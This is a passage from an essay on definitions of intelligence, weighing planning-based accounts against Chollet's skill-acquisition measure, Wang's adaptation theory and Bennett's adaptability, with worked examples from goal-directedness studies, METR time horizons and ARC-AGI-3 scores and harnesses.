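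Being able to plan is different from using the ability when it matters, as EVR's case showed. Tom Everitt and colleagues measured this difference in 2025. They had language models build towers from blocks in a simulated world, where a model might first have to measure the blocks with an unreliable instrument and then choose the best combination. They tested each of these skills separately, worked out how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task, and compared this with what it actually did. Their measure is roughly

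goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its skills allow − random result)

Suppose a model would build a 20-centimetre tower by choosing at random, could build a 60-centimetre one by fully using its separate skills, and actually builds a 50-centimetre one. Its goal-directedness is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.75. Most of the models scored below 1. They could do each part of a task but sometimes made too little effort, for example by taking too few measurements. Telling them to try harder had only a moderate effect. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its success at them, so it seems to be a separate characteristic that ordinary test scores don't measure.

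For longer work, the best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success. In METR's January 2026 figures, this time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

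A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The hours are the time a person would take, not the time the model spends, and a model fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. Most importantly for the planning definition, METR measures results, not how the model reached them. A system might in principle finish a twelve-hour task as Pengi chases bees, by responding sensibly to each situation as it arises. This seems unlikely for a large piece of software, where an early choice can make later work impossible, but we can't rule it out from the time horizon alone.

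### What these systems mean for the planning definition

The earlier models are harder to reconcile with the view that intelligence is planning. GPT-4 passed professional examinations and wrote working programs, but it failed about two thirds of the block-stacking problems, which most of the volunteers could solve. If its answers showed intelligence, then a system can be quite intelligent and still plan poorly. People who think GPT-4 only imitated intelligent writers will not accept this example, so it is weaker evidence than the canoeist. But it fits the view that planning is one of several parts of intelligence.

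Newer models partly satisfy the definition, since they can set a target, work towards it, and find long sequences of moves in unfamiliar problems. It is still unclear how often they compare the consequences of several actions, as the definition requires, rather than follow a course that resembles successful ones in their training. The same uncertainty applies to people, who may plan a holiday by thinking through the options or by repeating what they did last year.

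These models also separate planning from the non-rational sources of human goals. A language model that feels no hunger can help plan a meal once a hungry person gives it that goal. This fits Heylighen's view that such models can take their values from human writing and need no body of their own. But it does not show that a planner could do without any source of values. Everitt's models, for example, had a goal only because the experimenters asked for a tall tower.

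Sutton has since asked for more than a goal, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls both having a goal and learning central parts of intelligence. He says no AI system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he admits there may be an odd counterexample. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, is a counterexample, because it learned its own model of chess, Go and other games and used it to search for moves. Sutton's colleague Khurram Javed immediately narrows the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. That claim is easier to defend, because MuZero predicts a game one move at a time and doesn't plan in larger stages the way people plan a journey.

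Javed accepts that a language model can adjust to new information during a conversation, but points out that its weights stay the same afterwards. He contrasts this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

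## ARC-AGI-3 and intelligence as learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and treats the skills themselves as only its product. Under this definition, a person who relearns how to walk by watching her feet shows intelligence by learning something her neighbours never had to, even though she ends up walking no better than they do. The definition doesn't mention planning, and a system that plans well but never learns would have almost no intelligence under it.

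### Prior knowledge, experience and difficulty

Two systems can reach the same skill with very different amounts of help, so Chollet measures the help. He compares it with the shortest program that does the task well enough, and uses three quantities:

- Prior knowledge, P, is the share of that program that the system already contains before it starts practising.
- Experience, E, is the relevant information that practice offers and the system does not yet have. Chollet adds this up over every step of practice and divides by the length of the program. If the system fails to absorb something, it counts again the next time it comes up.
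- Generalisation difficulty, G, is the share of the program that would still be missing if we had both the system as it started and the simplest program that did perfectly in practice.

Chollet illustrates the third quantity with points on a line. A learner learns that the answer is "no" for −0.75 and "yes" for 0.15. One of the simplest rules that fits is to say "yes" to positive numbers. But the test includes −0.1, where the answer is "yes", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. The simplest rule that fits past examples may therefore prepare the learner poorly for new ones, and G measures how poorly.

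For a single task, the system's score is roughly

value × skill × G / (P + E)

Chollet averages this over all the tasks under consideration. "Value" is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.

Suppose a good strategy for an unfamiliar card game takes 1,000 bits to write down. Two programs each start with 200 of those bits and practise on the same ten lessons, each containing a different 80 of the missing 800 bits. The fast learner absorbs every lesson the first time, so its experience is 10 × 80 = 800 bits. Dividing by the strategy's 1,000 bits gives an E of 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only 8 bits of a lesson at a time, so it needs ten passes through the course. Each lesson contains 80 bits that are new to it on the first pass, 72 on the second, and so on down to 8 on the tenth, for a total of 440. Its experience over ten lessons is therefore 4,400 bits, and its E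 is 4.4.

A programmer writes 900 of the 1,000 bits into a third program. The program needs hardly any practice, but G is also very low because little is left to work out. If value and skill are both 1, the scores are as follows.

| Program | P | E | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner, 10 lessons | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner, 100 lessons | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Mostly written by a programmer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

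All three now play the game equally well, so nobody could rank them by watching them play.

### Why skill at a fixed goal proves little

Chollet argues that developers who know the task in advance can give a system as much skill as they like, either by building in knowledge or by supplying practice. Blockhead got its skill from knowledge Chapman built in, and Ruoss and colleagues' chess network got its skill from practice on Stockfish's estimates.

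Chollet also separates the system that learns from the program it produces. For a chess network, the learning system is the training procedure and the program is the trained network. Only the learning system can be intelligent under his definition. Stockfish looks far ahead during a game but learns nothing from one game to the next, so it would score close to zero. If Chollet is right, planning is not sufficient for intelligence.

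Chollet's definition departs from ordinary use. Suppose a seventy-year-old doctor recognises a rare disease at a glance because she saw two cases of it thirty years ago. By Chollet's definition, her intelligence lies in how quickly she learned from those two cases, but most people would also call the diagnosis itself intelligent, even if she can no longer learn much. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet wants a definition that helps researchers build better tests, and he doesn't claim that his is the one true definition. In Carnap's terms, he gives up some similarity to the everyday notion for fruitfulness.

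Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for every possible mind. He thinks human intelligence is specialised, much as human bodies are. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but they do worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest algorithms. He thinks we should compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

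Chollet's definition therefore depends on what people value, and it also takes the learner's goal as given. He assumes that the system aims to perform well, but writes, "We do not attempt to model why". In a footnote, he says that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way of getting the most sweets would be badly educated and would cope poorly with new situations. Children prepare for the future by playing games and learning facts they have no present use for, often out of curiosity. So how well someone learns may depend on wanting to know things that serve no current goal, which the formula does not represent.

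### A game without instructions

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks rely only on what psychologists think people know from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. This keeps P roughly equal for everyone.

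Developers may nevertheless have made their models good at the test by giving them practice. While solving a problem from its successor, ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, although nobody had told it what colours the numbers represented. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

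The foundation released a different kind of test in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task is a small video game that the player has never seen. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures, and conventions such as green for "go". Nobody explains the rules to the player. AI models are told "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but not what counts as winning.

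One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player isn't told this and sees only patches of colour. She might press a key to find out which patch she controls, and press it again to see what stops her. Anything else that moves could be a danger, a tool or decoration, and she can find out only by trying it. She learns what counts as winning when she meets the designer's condition and the level ends. First levels are deliberately easy. In another game, ls20, random moves win the first level once in 355 tries. Later levels require her to combine what she has learned.

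ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra learned the maze game tu93 when it could write and run programs. It first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added rules for combat, modelled how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what appeared on the screen. In another game, without these tools, Astra listed in its notes which mechanisms to extend, retract and shorten, and in what order. This is planning in the full sense, with a model, a goal and a sequence of steps worked out before acting. But Astra had to learn the model and discover the goal before it could plan, whereas people gave both to the General Problem Solver.

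### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number among the people who completed it, divides this by the number the AI system used, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and the system needs 20, it scores 25 per cent for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. A system that needs fewer actions than people earns a small bonus.

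Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a system matches people on the first level, takes twice as many actions as they do on the second and third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 uses the number of actions a system takes as a proxy for experience, one of the terms in Chollet's definition of intelligence. The foundation does not count reasoning between actions, so a system can do well by imagining what a move would do instead of trying it. The test therefore favours planning, even though Chollet's definition does not mention it.

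The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people trying each. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that everyone did.

### From half a per cent to nearly everything

The best AI system at release scored 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's April revision. Scores then rose very quickly.

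| Date in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test, revised in April | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | Official test | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

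A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize defines the Standard harness as minimal, identical for every company's models, and letting a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also uses the company's own methods for managing long sessions, such as keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compressing old material. The two September scores in the table come from different settings for how long Astra reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9 per cent, Astra scored 54.8 per cent on the Standard harness.

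The November score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't list the harness used. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95 per cent, matches the model's score with the Provider Adapter, so the later scores are probably comparable with that one. The same table gives 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Other models still do very badly. Meta's Muse Spark Open solved 89 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but scored 0.42 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that is good at finding the rule behind a few grids can still fail to work out how a new game works.

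The companies and the testers disagreed about harnesses before Astra appeared. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with these settings. According to The Decoder, the official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after each action, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

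Even a clever person would play badly if she forgot after every move why she had made it, so the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies.

A harness can also contain knowledge that people worked out about the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. The result of about 99 per cent is self-reported and covers only the public games. The foundation warns against using these games to measure progress, because they are easier and harness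 designers can study them in advance.

On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that a machine can learn a small unfamiliar world from as little experience as a person needs. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

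An ARC-AGI-3 score is weaker evidence about intelligence under Chollet's full definition, which also divides by prior knowledge. The foundation keeps most of the games secret and makes them unlike one another, but it acknowledges that a developer could train a model on many imitations. A model that had practised on thousands of such games would need fewer actions in a new one, and no one could tell from the number of actions that it had practised.

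### Finding a goal and forming one

The foundation says the games test four abilities: exploration, modelling, planning and goal-setting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the project, calls the last of these "goal acquisition". If Astra sets its own goals, its success might seem to answer the objection about where goals come from.

But Astra infers a goal that the designer has already written into the game as its winning condition. A player's guess about that condition is either right or wrong, and the player can find out which by playing. Jane had no hidden condition to discover when she decided that a good life for her included music. A player of tu93 who decided that chasing patrols was more fun than getting through the level would have formed a goal of her own, but she would score nothing for it.

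The test also provides the motivation to win. The models are told that winning is their goal, and the human players received at least $115 plus $5 for each game they solved. A few players abandoned the harder games and rushed through more of the easier ones. The foundation thought they had misunderstood the incentive and excluded their sessions from its analysis. Perhaps they had, but someone trying to collect as many $5 payments as possible might sensibly have done the same. A test of how well people pursue a goal works only if they share that goal, which is also the difficulty in Chen's example of the child who dislikes marshmallows.

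The planning definition does not require inferring a goal. A person who joins strangers playing an unfamiliar ball game, and works out from their cheers what they are trying to do, shows intelligence before she plans anything. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) presents records of people thinking aloud for ARC-AGI-3, and reports that earlier records of this kind do not show people discovering both how an unfamiliar world works and what its goal is. A defender of the planning definition can say that the player is only learning a fact about the game, much as Balleine's rats learned how good a food was when they were hungry. That seems right for these games, because "win" stays the final goal and the player learns only what counts as winning.

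A test of whether a system can form goals would have to drop both the instruction to win and the winning condition. We could put the system in a world with many things to do and see whether it took up a project, kept to it through difficulties, and gave it up if it proved pointless. This would be much harder to score, because there would be no human action count to compare against. ARC Prize accepts that its games have fixed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. It also says that Astra's result does not show that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

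### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

The computer scientist Pei Wang has long defended a rival definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system's knowledge is insufficient if it may be wrong or incomplete, and its resources are insufficient if it lacks the time or memory to consider everything relevant. The woman choosing between the bus and the bicycle is in this position, because she can't be sure about the traffic and has to leave soon.

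Chollet measures how much experience a system needs, while Wang's definition of intelligence requires that the system's resources be scarce. AIXI would fall outside Wang's definition because it can consider every program that fits its observations and never runs short of computing time. A computer that solves the Tower of Hanoi by trying every arrangement would too. Excluding it fits Newell and Simon's view that intelligence consists largely in avoiding search. But the definition seems too strict in some cases, since a person who has a whole afternoon for an easy puzzle is still intelligent.

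Wang's account of goals bears more directly on the objection. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he distinguishes original goals, which a system starts with or receives from outside, from derived goals, which it works out for itself. For people and other animals, the original goals are inborn drives. Goals multiply in the following way:

1. The system has a goal, such as getting enough to eat.
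2. It believes that something else would help, for example that work on a ship would pay for food.
3. This belief makes the work more desirable. If the work is desirable enough, given everything else the system wants, it becomes a goal too.
4. The system then pursues the new goal separately, without keeping a permanent link to the goal that produced it.

The last step means the derived goal can outlast the original goal or even get in its way, which Wang calls goal alienation. He gives three reasons why a system with limited resources would work like this. Tracking where every goal came from would take too much memory and time. A derived goal may also be useful to other goals, or become useful again later. And the system often can't tell whether a derived goal is still worth pursuing.

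Wang builds on the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 called the human version functional autonomy. One of Allport's examples was a man who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker in a city. Wang thinks that art, music and games also began as means to something else, and that people now enjoy them for their own sake. He suggests that all the motives that distinguish people from other animals may have developed this way.

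Being at sea is still a goal that guides what the banker does. If someone sold his boat, he would probably hire another or take a cabin on a cargo ship. Unlike the rats that kept pressing a lever for spoiled food, he isn't acting only from habit. Katsafanas set out to enjoy running for itself, but the banker never decided to love the sea, and might not be able to say when he began to.

Wang's account changes the objection's second premise, which traces human final goals largely to non-rational sources. The banker's love of the sea began with an inference about how to earn a living. It became a final goal when that inference stopped mattering, and that change need not have involved reasoning. His goal therefore has a partly rational origin, though it no longer depends on the reason that produced it. The planning definition explains why he first went to sea, but not why he now wants to go for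 its own sake.

Wang's account is plausible for the sailor but less complete for music. People learn to do many useful things, such as filling in tax forms, without coming to love them, and Wang does not explain which activities become goals in themselves. Pleasure is an obvious possible explanation, but it has non-rational sources of its own. He supports his account with an argument about how a limited system must work, not with experiments on people.

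Wang goes further and says that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system. He thinks a system that pursued only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be like an ordinary computer, doing literally what its users ask. But a system can check its goals against the original ones without proving them consistent. A woman who became a lawyer to help tenants, for example, can ask herself every few years whether her work still helps them. She will sometimes be wrong, so some drift is hard to avoid, but she can limit it.

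Wang agrees with Bostrom that intelligence does not restrict a system's original goals. But Bostrom's sand-counting machine keeps its final goal of counting sand. If Wang is right, a machine with limited memory might derive the goal of building better counting instruments and end up neglecting the sand. This suggests that many of the combinations of intelligence and goals that the orthogonality thesis allows would not last, though it doesn't contradict the thesis.

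### Adaptability as the measure

Adaptation is also central for the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, prefers Wang's definition to those of Chollet and of Legg and Hutter, because he thinks both of the others wrongly treat intelligence as a property of software alone. What a program achieves also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the world in which it acts, including the person who decides whether it has succeeded. He writes this as

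success = f₃(f₂(f₁))

where f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ the environment that judges the result. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result while the software stays the same, so Bennett thinks it pointless to make claims about success based on f₁ alone. Leike and Hutter's proofs about reference machines are one example. Astra's two scores are a more practical one, if we count the harness as part of f₂, because the same model went from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent when only the harness changed.

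Bennett therefore compares whole systems. If A can complete every task that B can, and some that B can't, A is more adaptable. He intends this comparison to cover how much experience and energy a system uses, because a faster learner will be able to do things that a slower one cannot. Suppose two people watch the same three table repairs and can then both mend tables. Bennett argues that the one who learns more from each example will also be able to mend something the other can't, such as a chair.

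This comparison needs no weights, so it avoids the dispute about how much each task should count, but it leaves most pairs unranked. An engineer can design a bridge and a spider can catch flies in a web it makes from its own body, but neither can do everything the other can. To rank them, we again have to decide which tasks matter.

Bennett also refuses to separate goals from intelligence. He treats a system's purpose as what it does, and says that having a particular body implies a set of goals. This rightly connects a system's goals to its needs, as the enactive view does, without requiring the system to be alive. But if a system's purpose is whatever it does, it is hard to say that it has failed. EVR lost his savings in a bad partnership, and nobody would say that losing them was his purpose. Bennett could reply that EVR's body implied other goals, such as having enough to eat, but the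 goal of making a partnership succeed does not follow from having a human body.

In the same work, Bennett writes that models like GPT-4 struggle with novelty and always will, because there are few examples of anything new. Astra's results count against extending that prediction to later language models, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. Bennett's standard for artificial general intelligence is more demanding, since it requires a system to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. Among other things, the system would need motives, useful experiments, and a sense of when to explore and when to use what it already knows. Astra ran useful experiments in tu93 to find out how the patrols moved, but a scientist would also have to decide whether the patrols were worth studying.
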